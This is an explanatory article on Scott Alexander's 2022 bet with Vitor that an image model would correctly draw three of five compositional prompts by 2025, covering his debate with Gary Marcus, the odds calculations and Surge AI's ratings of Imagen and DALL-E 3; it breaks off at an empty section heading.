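# Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality in AI image models, 2022 to 2025

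## How the bet arose and what its terms were

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an AI system would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes from written descriptions. In September 2022 he announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim after outside raters clearly accepted only one of the scenes. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five, and the judge the two had named in advance agreed that Alexander had won (Astral Codex Ten, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, 2025).

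### Image models and compositionality

An image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It learns to do this from a very large collection of pictures with captions. Its text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. If those numbers leave out a detail of the prompt, the model can get that detail right only by luck or because such pictures usually show it.

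Compositionality means building the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement. "Horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" use the same three words, so a system that registers only which words occur cannot distinguish the two scenes. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image model in the spring of 2022, had trouble with this. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander gave the example of a prompt for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. The four colours can be assigned to the four objects in 24 ways, only one of which is correct, and the objects must also be in the right positions. DALL-E 2's pictures included most of the shapes and colours, but with colours on the wrong objects or objects in the wrong places.

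Alexander thought that DALL-E 2 put the sphere on the cube more often than chance would predict, so it was picking up some of the arrangement described in the prompt. Surge AI, the data-labelling company whose raters later judged the images, was more critical. It asked DALL-E 2 for a red cat on a blue dog beside a purple lake, with a black pig in the sky. No picture had a blue dog or a flying pig, and in two of them the cat sat on the pig. Surge compared the model to a "bag of words", a method that counts the words in a text and ignores their order.

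### From stained glass to a wager

Alexander had run into the problem while trying to decorate a window. He wanted a twelve-part stained glass design showing the "Virtues of Rationality" to print on window film, and a friend with access to DALL-E 2 let him try it. He described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, which Scene Wiki's *DALL-E* page dates to 30 May 2022. The image of Charles Darwin studying finches came out well. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, shown with his pet moose, looked a little like Santa Claus, and when Alexander changed the moose to a reindeer, DALL-E 2 gave Brahe a red suit and cap. When Alexander asked for the Reverend Thomas Bayes dressed in black, it drew a man standing in front of a stained glass window instead of a man depicted in one.

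The bet grew out of Alexander's trouble making a panel for Scholarship with DALL-E 2. He wanted it to show Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the pirate research library Sci-Hub, among bookshelves with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. The model drew libraries with windows in them, and none of the first pictures included the key. Alexander replaced "library" with "bookshelves" in the prompt, which removed the reason to draw a window, but the quality dropped sharply. When he replaced Elbakyan with the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, the model added lace collars. Some attempts fused the woman with the bird.

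Alexander thought that DALL-E 2 could not separate style from subject, and that every object in a scene influenced everything else in it. Things that usually appear together in pictures were overriding the combination that the prompt described. But he declined to call these faults inherent to AI art. He guessed that a "slightly better language model" would solve most of them, and that the ability to look at a sample picture for its style would solve the rest. He expected them to disappear with "a few months of future research". His guess about language models amounts to a guess that most of the faults lay in the text encoder, the part of the system that reads the prompt. The bet tested only the language model remedy, because its terms provided for written prompts and no sample pictures.

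Vitor objected in the comments under the Astral Codex Ten post. Vitor wrote that systems like DALL-E could not handle meaning when doing so requires "an actual internal world model" (a representation of what things exist and how they relate to one another), and called this "the very heart of the issue". In Vitor's view, language models had the same weakness and did well only when a request left a lot of room for interpretation, as with poetry or fanciful stories that need little internal logic. Truly solving the problem therefore seemed "AI-complete" to Vitor, meaning that it would require human-level general intelligence, which a few months of research would not produce.

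Vitor also brought up Alexander's 2020 suggestion that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, in about two years. Vitor called this forecast naive and thought Alexander was being equally naive now. Alexander answered that he had labelled the forecast "irresponsible" when he made it, and that models had since grown from 175 billion parameters to 10 trillion. His main point was that greater scale had been enough for newer models to fix almost all the flaws that people had once cited as proof of the limits of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

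Vitor had offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to make the disagreement testable. Alexander first offered to bet $100 that before 2025 an AI could make the picture of the stained glass woman with the library, the raven and the key. Vitor wanted a day or two to consider whether this tested the core of the disagreement, then asked for three successes out of five prompts. The prompts should be similarly complex, come from different domains and stack their concepts in different ways. Vitor's off-the-cuff example was two interacting objects, each with two relevant properties. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, which Scene Wiki dates to 7 June, explains why Alexander took the bet.

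### The five prompts and the rules

Alexander wrote the prompts. Each one names a style and then a scene:

1. Stained glass: "a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder", and then "with a key in its mouth".
2. Oil painting: "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat".
3. Digital art: "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail", crossing a desert.
4. 3D render: "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick".
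5. Pixel art: "a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball".

Most of these are somewhat simpler than Vitor's example. The farmer prompt, for instance, has a person in a place, a ball of a specified colour, and one action linking the two.

On 1 June 2025, Alexander and Vitor would give the prompts to whichever image model Alexander judged best. The model would draw ten images for each prompt, as DALL-E 2 did, and would pass the prompt if at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular". Alexander would win the bet if the model passed at least three of the five prompts, and otherwise Vitor would win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog whether he won or lost. If they disagreed about the images, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern would decide, or someone called Cassander if Gwern did not want to.

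Companies in 2022 often kept their strongest models private, so the terms covered models that neither bettor could use. Either bettor could persuade someone with access to run the prompts. If neither could, they would look at the companies' public demonstrations, which Alexander assumed would be "rigged", and try to agree on whether either bettor was obviously right. If they could not agree, neither would pay.

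Two later accounts of the terms do not match this text. Surge AI put Alexander's possible winnings at $3,000, but the terms in the comment thread set them at $100, which is also the amount Alexander asked Vitor for in 2025. Nothing in their exchange explains the larger figure, which looks like Surge's mistake. Alexander also recalled in 2025 that he and Vitor had agreed to let robots stand in for humans because some models refused to draw humans. The original terms contain no such clause, and in September 2022 Alexander described the robots as "not-in-the-original-bet". If they did agree to this, they did so after setting the original terms.

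### What makes the prompts hard

Each prompt asks for something that pictures don't usually show. Lipstick usually goes on people, and in 2022 DALL-E 2 put it on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Top hats usually go on men rather than cats, and a bell is easier to imagine round a llama's neck than on its tail. The raven prompt has the longest chain of relations, with a key in the mouth of a bird on the shoulder of a woman in a library, and "stained glass" has to apply to the whole picture rather than to the library's windows.

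The farmer prompt has two difficulties, although it looks the easiest. Basketballs are usually orange, and a cathedral has no fields or animals to show that the person is a farmer. In 2025, an Astral Codex Ten reader wondered whether a red basketball was like a wineglass filled to the brim or a clock showing 6:37, where models tend to draw the standard version of the object instead.

Some of the wording is also ambiguous, since grammatically the man in the factory could be wearing the top hat and the astronaut could be wearing the lipstick. Readers on Astral Codex Ten compared this to the old joke about shooting an elephant in one's pyjamas. One of them argued that the intended meaning can still be worked out, because anyone who wanted the hat on the man would have ordered the words differently, and because the prompts are obviously silly. The same reader thought that in ordinary speech,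 the wording would probably mean that the man was wearing the hat.

The other three prompts are less ambiguous. In the raven prompt, "its" refers to the bird, since a woman's mouth would be "her" mouth. The tail in the llama prompt must be the llama's because children don't have tails, and the farmer must be the one holding the basketball because a cathedral can't.

Two of the five prompts are seriously ambiguous, and in both the unintended reading describes the more ordinary scene. Failures on the cat and fox prompts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that put the hat on the man might have parsed the sentence correctly and drawn the likelier meaning. Soon after the bet became public, a reader asked whether a grammatical but unintended reading would earn credit. The terms did not address this, except by providing for a judge.

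### How much the terms required

"Correct in every particular" is a strict standard for a picture, but one success in ten tries is a lenient one for a model. The balance between the two can be worked out. Suppose that each image has a probability p of being entirely right. All ten images for a prompt then fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so the model passes the prompt with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

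Alexander wins with three, four or five passes. Adding up the binomial probabilities for those cases gives

P(win) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

| Chance that one image is right (p) | Chance of passing a prompt (q) | Chance that Alexander wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

Alexander could therefore win with an unreliable model. One that drew the scene correctly in an average of one image in fifteen would have given him even odds, and one that did so in one in ten would have made him the clear favourite.

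The calculation assumes that the five prompts are equally hard and that the images are independent, but neither is quite true. Images from a single model tend to share mistakes. For example, one reader of the stained glass post noticed that Tycho Brahe's telescope pointed at his nose or mouth in every picture. When a model gets a prompt wrong in the same way each time, ten tries are little more likely to succeed than one, so the real chance of a pass is lower than the formula gives.

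Unequal difficulty among the prompts can also affect the chance of winning. A model that gets each of three prompts right in 20% of images, and the other two in none, averages 12%. It wins 71% of the time, because it has to pass all three prompts it can get right. A model with 12% on every prompt would win 86% of the time.

Alexander's right to choose the model could improve his odds further. A reader pointed out in September 2022 that trying five models and counting the one that wins is like taking fifty images from one model instead of ten. At p = 5%, a single model wins about a third of the time, but if five equally good models each have an independent try, at least one wins about 85% of the time. To keep the bet fair, another reader proposed using trial runs to pick the best model and then running the prompts on it afresh.

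Another proposal was to require eight correct images in ten, because hats are on heads often enough that a model could get one picture right by accident. Under that rule, a model would have needed about a 74% chance of getting each image right, rather than 6.7%, to have an even chance of passing each prompt. In September 2022, Vitor also decided that the one-in-ten rule had been "too lenient", but he was happy to let it stand.

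## What Alexander, Vitor and Marcus disagreed about in 2022

Alexander wrote a post on Astral Codex Ten, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, explaining why he expected to win. Most of the post was about Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for years that larger neural networks alone would not produce human-like intelligence. Marcus answered on his own blog, and within about a week in June 2022 each had written two long posts. Their argument went well beyond the five prompts, and much of it concerned language models.

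### A track record of fixed failures

Alexander described a cycle that starts when a company releases an impressive model. A critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at a trivial task and concludes that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critics find a slightly harder one. Alexander thought that DALL-E 2 was at the stage where critics point out failures. He predicted that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E-3 that was much bigger but "otherwise basically no different", and that it could solve all these problems.

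Alexander's evidence came from rerunning Marcus's old examples. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of failures by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. For instance, when a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander gave nine of these prompts, word for word, to the newest version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own by hand. GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the marking was.

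Alexander thought some of the remaining errors were reasonable. GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and he pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt to ask about a Trenton native's most likely first language, GPT-3 produced "English".

He then gave the newer GPT-3 six prompts that the original had failed, taken from a 2020 article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one, somebody absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original had continued with "You are now dead", while the newer version had the drinker take a sip to check the taste. Alexander scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six. He gave it half a mark for a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, because it wrote that this was inappropriate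 but that the court might excuse it.

Alexander wrote that the next model corrected each of Marcus's examples within a year or two, though on his own strict count 5.5 of the 15 prompts were still wrong. He stressed that none of this meant Marcus was wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a primitive chatbot that would greet a user again in the middle of a conversation. An upgrade could fix that fault without giving ELIZA anything like human intelligence.

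### What the retests could not detect

Davis pointed out that Alexander had tried only prompts that the older version got wrong, so he could see improvement but not backsliding. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran their whole set of 80 examples on the newer version. The success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50%, but some answers had got worse. In one example, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

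Retesting only the prompts that a model once failed can exaggerate its progress, because GPT-3's answers varied from run to run. If a model always has a 50% chance of getting any prompt right, it will get four or more of six old failures right about a third of the time without improving at all. Real prompts differ in difficulty, and the ones a model has failed are probably harder than average, so it would usually get fewer right by chance. Even so, four or five correct answers out of six is weak evidence of progress.

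The full rerun is not strong evidence against progress either. With 80 examples, chance could explain both the rise of five percentage points and the failure to find a larger one. Davis and Marcus also marked strictly, failing an otherwise sensible answer about eating soup because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They reported that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but their tally mostly did not reflect this improvement.

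Another problem with attributing the improvement to size is that Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Any improvement from that training is weak evidence of what a bigger model would do. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is better evidence for scaling, and Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer had risen between those two models.

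### Horse rides astronaut

Marcus set out his case about image models in *Horse rides astronaut*, shortly before the bet. Google's new model, Imagen, could draw an astronaut riding a horse, a scene OpenAI had made famous. Marcus pointed out that Imagen failed when the prompt reversed the roles, and all four of the pictures he showed were wrong.

Some defenders of the model suggested that it had learned that horses don't ride astronauts, or that its training pictures were at fault. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by describing the scene more specifically. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the picture but did not understand the plain request for it. He thought this also cast doubt on its success in drawing an astronaut riding a horse, since something like keyword matching could explain that success.

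Marcus and Alexander both blamed the system's handling of language, but they disagreed about how to fix it. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to be enough. Marcus called for a system capable of true compositionality, which he believed nobody yet knew how to build. Imagen and DALL-E 2 took in a prompt as a string of words and had no step for working out its grammatical structure, so he called it "wishful thinking" to expect them to be fully sensitive to that structure.

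However, he inferred too much from the reworded prompt. A model might weigh the wording of a prompt against what pictures usually show. A short prompt for an unusual scene would then fail while a more detailed one succeeded, even if the model had some grasp of who was riding whom. Marcus acknowledged that he relied on other people's examples because Google had not let him try Imagen.

The argument about structure goes back to *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They started from what they called systematicity. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), they defined this to mean that a person who can understand aRb, where a and b are objects and R is a relation, can necessarily understand bRa. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Marcus did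 not cite Fodor and Pylyshyn in his post, but his example has the same form as theirs.

A system that works with symbols has this ability automatically. It can represent "saw" with one slot for the person seeing and another for the person seen, so swapping the names requires no new skill. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and its basic design doesn't guarantee that learning one sentence will let it understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to explain, without assuming a system of structured symbols, why human abilities come in such pairs.

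Fodor and Pylyshyn did not rule out neural networks altogether. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) notes that they considered whether networks might implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. If a large network could learn to do that by itself, Alexander could be right about scaling even if thought requires a symbolic system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued.

Their argument also concerned how the mind represents things, so correct pictures alone would not answer it. Researchers still disagree about whether any network has met the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) that none has. They tested a model that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented as matching human systematicity, and found that it did poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training data.

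### The general failure and the bet on GPT-4

Marcus's reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted that newer models had fixed several of his examples. But Marcus thought the underlying problem was the lack of "cognitive models of the world", and that more data about how people string words together would not provide them. He cared about whether the same general kinds of failure kept appearing, a point he repeated when Alexander claimed victory in 2025. When Marcus replied in 2022, Davis had just found a new failure. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", which was known to improve the model's reasoning. GPT-3 answered that a new cow would take nine months to be born, so the dead one would be alive again in nine months.

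This is a good reason to test models on new examples instead of old ones. It also makes Marcus's position hard to refute, because someone can always find another failure. Marcus eventually promised, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, to post a video admitting that he was wrong if a bigger but otherwise unchanged GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

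Marcus also offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He had claimed that the next model would fix particular known faults, and it could do that and still have plenty of others. Marcus later called the offer a "sucker bet".

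Under the offer, Marcus and Davis could have chosen their questions after seeing the model, and they would have won even if failures had become rare. Vitor's bet had the opposite weakness, because it fixed five prompts three years ahead and developers can train a model to handle known examples. Marcus stayed out of it for that reason. A better test would have measured how often a model failed on new prompts of an agreed kind.

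### World models as deep pattern-matching

In his second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned to the larger question of whether scaling could reach human ability. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and he gave the human brain 100 trillion, a figure he called "irresponsible". On those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. Alexander did not see how Marcus could conclude from this that scaling would fall short.

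He also doubted that a world model was a separate ability that GPT-3 lacked. He thought brains start by predicting simple patterns and build up deeper ones, and some of the deepest come to work like a model of the world. He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%, which would be 11 and 9.5 out of the 15 prompts. Alexander asked whether the child had a world model.

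The comparison with a five-year-old weakens the argument that GPT-3's silly mistakes show it has no world model, since few people would say that a five-year-old has none. But testing one child on 15 questions cannot show that GPT-3 reasons as children do. Marcus replied that human mistakes were the wrong standard. He wrote that people are bad at arithmetic, but that nobody should claim to have built general intelligence by making a machine that makes arithmetic mistakes.

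In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Alexander had linked to, Gwern had already described how pattern-matching might turn into something deeper. A small network can do well by memorising sums, but as the data grow there are too many to memorise, and eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to do arithmetic. The same could happen with pictures if the training data contained enough unusual scenes that keyword matching worked poorly. But if nearly every picture of an astronaut and a horse has the astronaut on top, keyword matching still works.

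Alexander put himself "close to 50-50" on his theory. He objected that Marcus treated the question as closer to settled than it was.

### The forecasts, seen from 2026

Alexander made five forecasts instead of accepting the GPT-4 bet. Three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that most people would agree has general, human-level ability. Marcus gave his own odds for two of these.

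| Forecast | Alexander, 2022 | Marcus, 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Basically agreed | True |
| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague | Open |
| AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too loosely worded | Open |
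| It also needs no paradigm shift centred on adding symbolic systems by hand | 66% | 20% | Open |
| It needs no further paradigm shift at all, beyond additions such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% | 10% | Open |

Marcus has in effect conceded that the forecast of a significantly better model was right. In April 2026 he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that this advance was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is built around a large language model (LLM).

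The forecast about embarrassing errors has three years left. Alexander's example of success was a model beating a ten-year-old at questions like Marcus's, which current models could very probably do, but "few or no embarrassing errors" is a stricter standard. In *My AI Opinions*, in June 2026, Alexander wrote that AI was becoming more intelligent faster than its stupidest mistakes were disappearing.

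Nobody can settle the other three until AGI arrives. In the same post, Alexander defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. Even after it arrives, the two sides would have to agree on what a paradigm shift is. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander listed two landmark discoveries from 2022 onwards: training chatbots on human feedback, and having models reason at length before they answer. If either counts as a paradigm shift, his 40% forecast is already in doubt.

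Marcus thinks the shift to symbols has begun. He credits Claude Code's success to the conventional program around its language model, which includes a large set of if-then rules, and calls the combination "neurosymbolic". He also applies that term to any model that calls ordinary code. By that standard, almost any useful AI product would count as evidence for his view, including one that improved mostly because of a better neural network.

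Marcus accepted Alexander's last two forecasts as bets, but they never agreed on terms. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander compared their odds, changed "proves" to "evidence" in a passage that Marcus felt misrepresented him, and ended the exchange.

### Three claims and one bet

The June posts mixed three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Faults like DALL-E 2's will be fixed soon.** Alexander called this his main point and doubted that Marcus wanted to dispute it. Vitor did dispute it, on the ground that truly solving the problem would take human-level intelligence.
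- **Scaling alone will fix them.** Alexander's prediction of a bigger but otherwise unchanged DALL-E-3 amounts to this. Marcus expected that the general problem would need a new approach, probably one that included symbols.
- **Scaling leads to human-level understanding.** Alexander thought this was a live possibility, and Marcus thought it unlikely.

Vitor's bet tested only the claim that the faults would be fixed soon, and only in part. It allowed three years instead of the "few months" Alexander had originally guessed, and he needed only three of the five prompts to succeed. Although Alexander credited size in the title of his post, the terms let him choose any image model, so a system with a hand-built grammar module of the kind Marcus favoured could have won him the bet.

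The result could still be evidence about the other claims. If much larger models had failed in 2025, that would have been substantial evidence against the claim that scaling alone would fix the faults. A success would support that claim only if it came from size rather than a change in design or training. A success without human-level AI would also show that these scenes did not require it, although Vitor's argument seemed to imply that they did. Vitor could answer that drawing three odd scenes is not "truly solving" the problem.

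## How the images were judged, from 2022 to 2025

Between September 2022 and June 2025, people tried the five prompts on at least eight image models. The score depended on the judge as well as the model. Imagen and its later version, Imagen 3, each got different scores from different people.

| Date of images | Model | Judge | Passes | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 | None |
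| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Alexander | 0 | None |
| September 2022 | Parti | Alexander | 2 | Not named |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | Alexander | 3 | Cat, llama, farmer |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | Surge AI, ten raters | 1 | Cat (raters split evenly on the llama) |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI, five raters | 0 | None |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI, five raters | 2 | Cat, farmer |
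| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A forum user | 4 | All but the raven |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 | Cat, llama, farmer |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, then Gwern | 5 | All |

### The claim of September 2022

Three months after making the bet, Alexander had found people who could run his prompts on newer models, though he forgot to test Midjourney. Two of the models, Imagen and Parti, belonged to Google, which rarely let outsiders use them. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Imagen had passed three prompts and so won him the bet. Parti had passed two, and it drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted.

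Imagen would not draw people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Alexander counted the cat, the llama and the farmer as passes, but he admitted that he was being generous about the farmer. He called the robot "sort of an attempt" at a farmer because it wore a little hat, and he argued for leniency because asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw.

Alexander had been stricter with DALL-E 2. When it drew a farmer in front of a cathedral instead of inside one, he failed the image, though he wrote that he would have passed it if he were being kind. By the same standard, Imagen would have had two passes at most.

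Astral Codex Ten readers also objected that the robots changed the test. Pictures often show men in top hats but seldom robots, so a model would be less likely to move the hat from the cat to a robot. One reader tried this on DALL-E mini, a small public model, describing the cat scene in short sentences. When the prompt mentioned a man, he wore a top hat in all nine pictures, but when it mentioned a robot, two of nine pictures were right.

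Another reader gave DALL-E the robot version of the bet's own prompt, and all eight pictures had the hat on the robot instead of the cat. Using a robot probably made the cat prompt easier, but a model could still fail it. Alexander was probably right that it made the farmer prompt harder, since pictures of robot farmers are rare.

Vitor did not accept the result. He disputed the images of the farmer and the llama, the latter because the only unmistakable bell was in the robot's hand. He had some sympathy for the robot substitution but suggested agreeing on new prompts to avoid the problem. He expected to lose eventually and wrote that he felt he was "just dragging out the inevitable for a few months".

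### The argument over access

Marcus objected to how Alexander had obtained the pictures as well as to his conclusions. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) accused Google of giving "exclusive access to a friendly journalist" instead of letting sceptical scientists test Imagen. He had asked for access repeatedly and received no answer. Tristan Thrush, who led the work on a much larger test of compositionality, had publicly offered to help Google run it on Imagen and was still waiting for a reply almost four months later. Marcus guessed that Google had tried the test privately and failed.

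Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that Google had not "snookered" him and that any fault was his own. He had been "begging" for someone to run the prompts, and a Google employee got permission and ran them exactly as he requested. Alexander insisted that Google had not deceived him because he was grateful that it sometimes helped amateurs, and he worried that such accusations would make it less willing to help. He later added that he had never had official access, and that the employee was a reader of his blog.

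If this account is right, Google did not plan the episode as publicity, and Marcus offered no evidence that it had. His complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, because Google had not done the same for him or Thrush, as he pointed out after Alexander's reply. Sceptics therefore could not repeat the test or try other prompts, and had only the pictures Alexander published to argue about.

### Surge AI's first review

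Edwin Chen of Surge AI then had his company's raters judge the pictures. Alexander had received ten per prompt and posted four, always including the best, and Surge seems to have used the posted versions. Chen acknowledged that lipstick might be visible on the fox at a higher resolution. The six unposted pictures per prompt probably did not matter much, since Alexander wrote that they changed little.

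Surge AI began by showing people the images without the prompts and asking them to guess the prompts. None of them mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or a cathedral. They described the raven as being on the robot's head instead of its shoulder, and they mistook the key for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut.

Chen ran this exercise "just for fun", and it is too harsh a way to score the images, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. No one who tried to guess the cat prompt mentioned a factory either, and some thought the robot and cat were on a stage. Yet most raters who knew the prompt accepted pictures of that scene.

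Surge based its verdict on ten raters who saw each picture together with its prompt:

- **Cat:** Nine of the ten accepted the best picture, and seven accepted each of two others. Most objections concerned the factory or whether the robot was looking at the cat.
- **Llama:** Five accepted the best picture. The others doubted that the globe on the llama's rump was a bell, wondered whether the robot was holding it, or thought the robot looked like a teenager instead of a child.
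- **Farmer:** Nobody thought that any of the robots looked like a farmer. The raters also did not think the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red.
- **Fox:** Nobody saw lipstick on the fox, and most thought the picture was not quite a 3D render.
- **Raven:** The bird was not on the robot's shoulder and had no key in its mouth.

Chen concluded that only the cat prompt clearly passed and that the llama was arguable. Ten raters are too few to settle the llama, because a five-to-five vote is compatible with anything from about 20% to 80% of a larger group accepting the picture. But Alexander's claim would have failed even if the llama had passed, because he also needed the farmer. All ten raters rejected the farmer, and the chance of that would be about one in a thousand if half of all possible raters would have accepted it.

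A reader defended the farmer picture by saying that the bet was about composition, not about drawing farmers. That objection fits some of the raters' complaints, such as those about the robot's apparent age or whether a picture looked like an oil painting. It doesn't fit the missing farmer, because the prompt asked for a robot that was also a farmer and Imagen drew only the robot. In any case, the terms required every detail of the scene to be correct, which favours the raters' strict judging over Alexander's more lenient view.

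Surge also compared Imagen with DALL-E 2. Twenty raters saw both models' pictures for each prompt, without knowing which model had made which, and rated their relative accuracy on a five-point scale. They preferred Imagen for the raven and the llama, and slightly preferred it for the cat. They preferred DALL-E 2 for the fox, and slightly preferred it for the farmer.

The raters' comments on those last two prompts undercut Alexander's account of the progress since June. He thought that Imagen had at least put the lipstick on the fox, but the raters found lipstick on foxes only in DALL-E 2's pictures. They also noticed plants and other farm details in most of DALL-E 2's farmer pictures, whereas Imagen's left out the farmer. One rater still preferred Imagen's farmer set because one picture showed a robot in a cathedral with a red basketball, though preferring a set did not mean judging that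 it passed.

Alexander withdrew his claim. According to Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* page, which reproduces his announcement, he wrote that most people thought one or two of the prompts had passed, "rather than the 3 I claimed". He added the claim to his public list of mistakes and apologised to "Vitor and others".

### DALL-E 3 falls one prompt short

Surge repeated the test in January 2024 with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Both could draw people, so the prompts no longer needed robots in their place. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported that five raters judged ten pictures from each model for every prompt.

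Midjourney got none of its 50 pictures right. It merged men with cats and astronauts with foxes, and one farmer picture had a basketball for a sun and trees growing out of basketballs. DALL-E 3 got nine pictures right for the cat prompt, two for the farmer prompt and none for the other three. It therefore passed two prompts, one fewer than needed to win the bet.

DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 pictures right, or 22%, which would have been more than enough to win if the correct pictures had been spread more evenly across the prompts. A model with a 22% chance of success on every picture would pass at least three prompts more than 99% of the time. Eleven correct pictures placed at random among the 50 would all fall on just two prompts about once in 22,000 tries. DALL-E 3 drew a cat in a top hat almost every time, but it fell short because it never drew the bell near the llama's tail or the key near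 the raven.

The fox was much closer. In one picture it wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held it but it was unclear whether it wore lipstick. Chen showed both pictures to people who write detailed prompts for training image models and asked them to describe them. They described the first fox as floating. In the second picture, one person saw a cherry coming out of the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue.

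This is a fair reason to reject both pictures, because the descriptions contradicted the prompt rather than just omitting part of it. Still, the result depended on small judgements. DALL-E 3 would have had three passes if the raters had accepted either fox, and one if they had been stricter about the basketball. Chen wrote that even the red basketballs could have been more obviously red.

Luck could have mattered too. With two near misses on the fox, another ten pictures might well have included a success.

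### The forecasters and Chen's authority

Many people had expected DALL-E 3 or one of its rivals to win. In December 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus had opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, which required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The question drew 85 forecasters and its page shows a community forecast of 90%, but the answer was no.

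Alexander later gave the prediction market forecast as 62%, but didn't name the market. Chen's review included charts from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, so the lower figure may be Manifold's. Alexander described market users as "outraged". One asked whether Chen was kidding, and another called him an asshole.

Their anger is understandable, given how close the fox pictures were. But the Metaculus question was about whether Chen would be satisfied, so forecasters had to predict his judgment as well as the technology. His 2022 review had already shown how strictly his raters marked.

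Gwern was the agreed judge of the bet, so Chen had no authority over it. Chen's first review mattered because Alexander chose to accept it. Chen's second review could settle the forecasting questions that relied on his verdict, but Alexander and Vitor could continue the bet whatever he decided.

Surge sells human evaluation of AI models, so Chen had a business reason to show that paid raters catch mistakes that enthusiasts miss. But he gave little sign of hostility to Alexander's side. In 2022 he described Surge's staff as AI optimists and predicted that models would soon get all five prompts right. In 2024 he was still confident that Alexander would win the bet by 2025.

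### Imagen 3 and the missing referee

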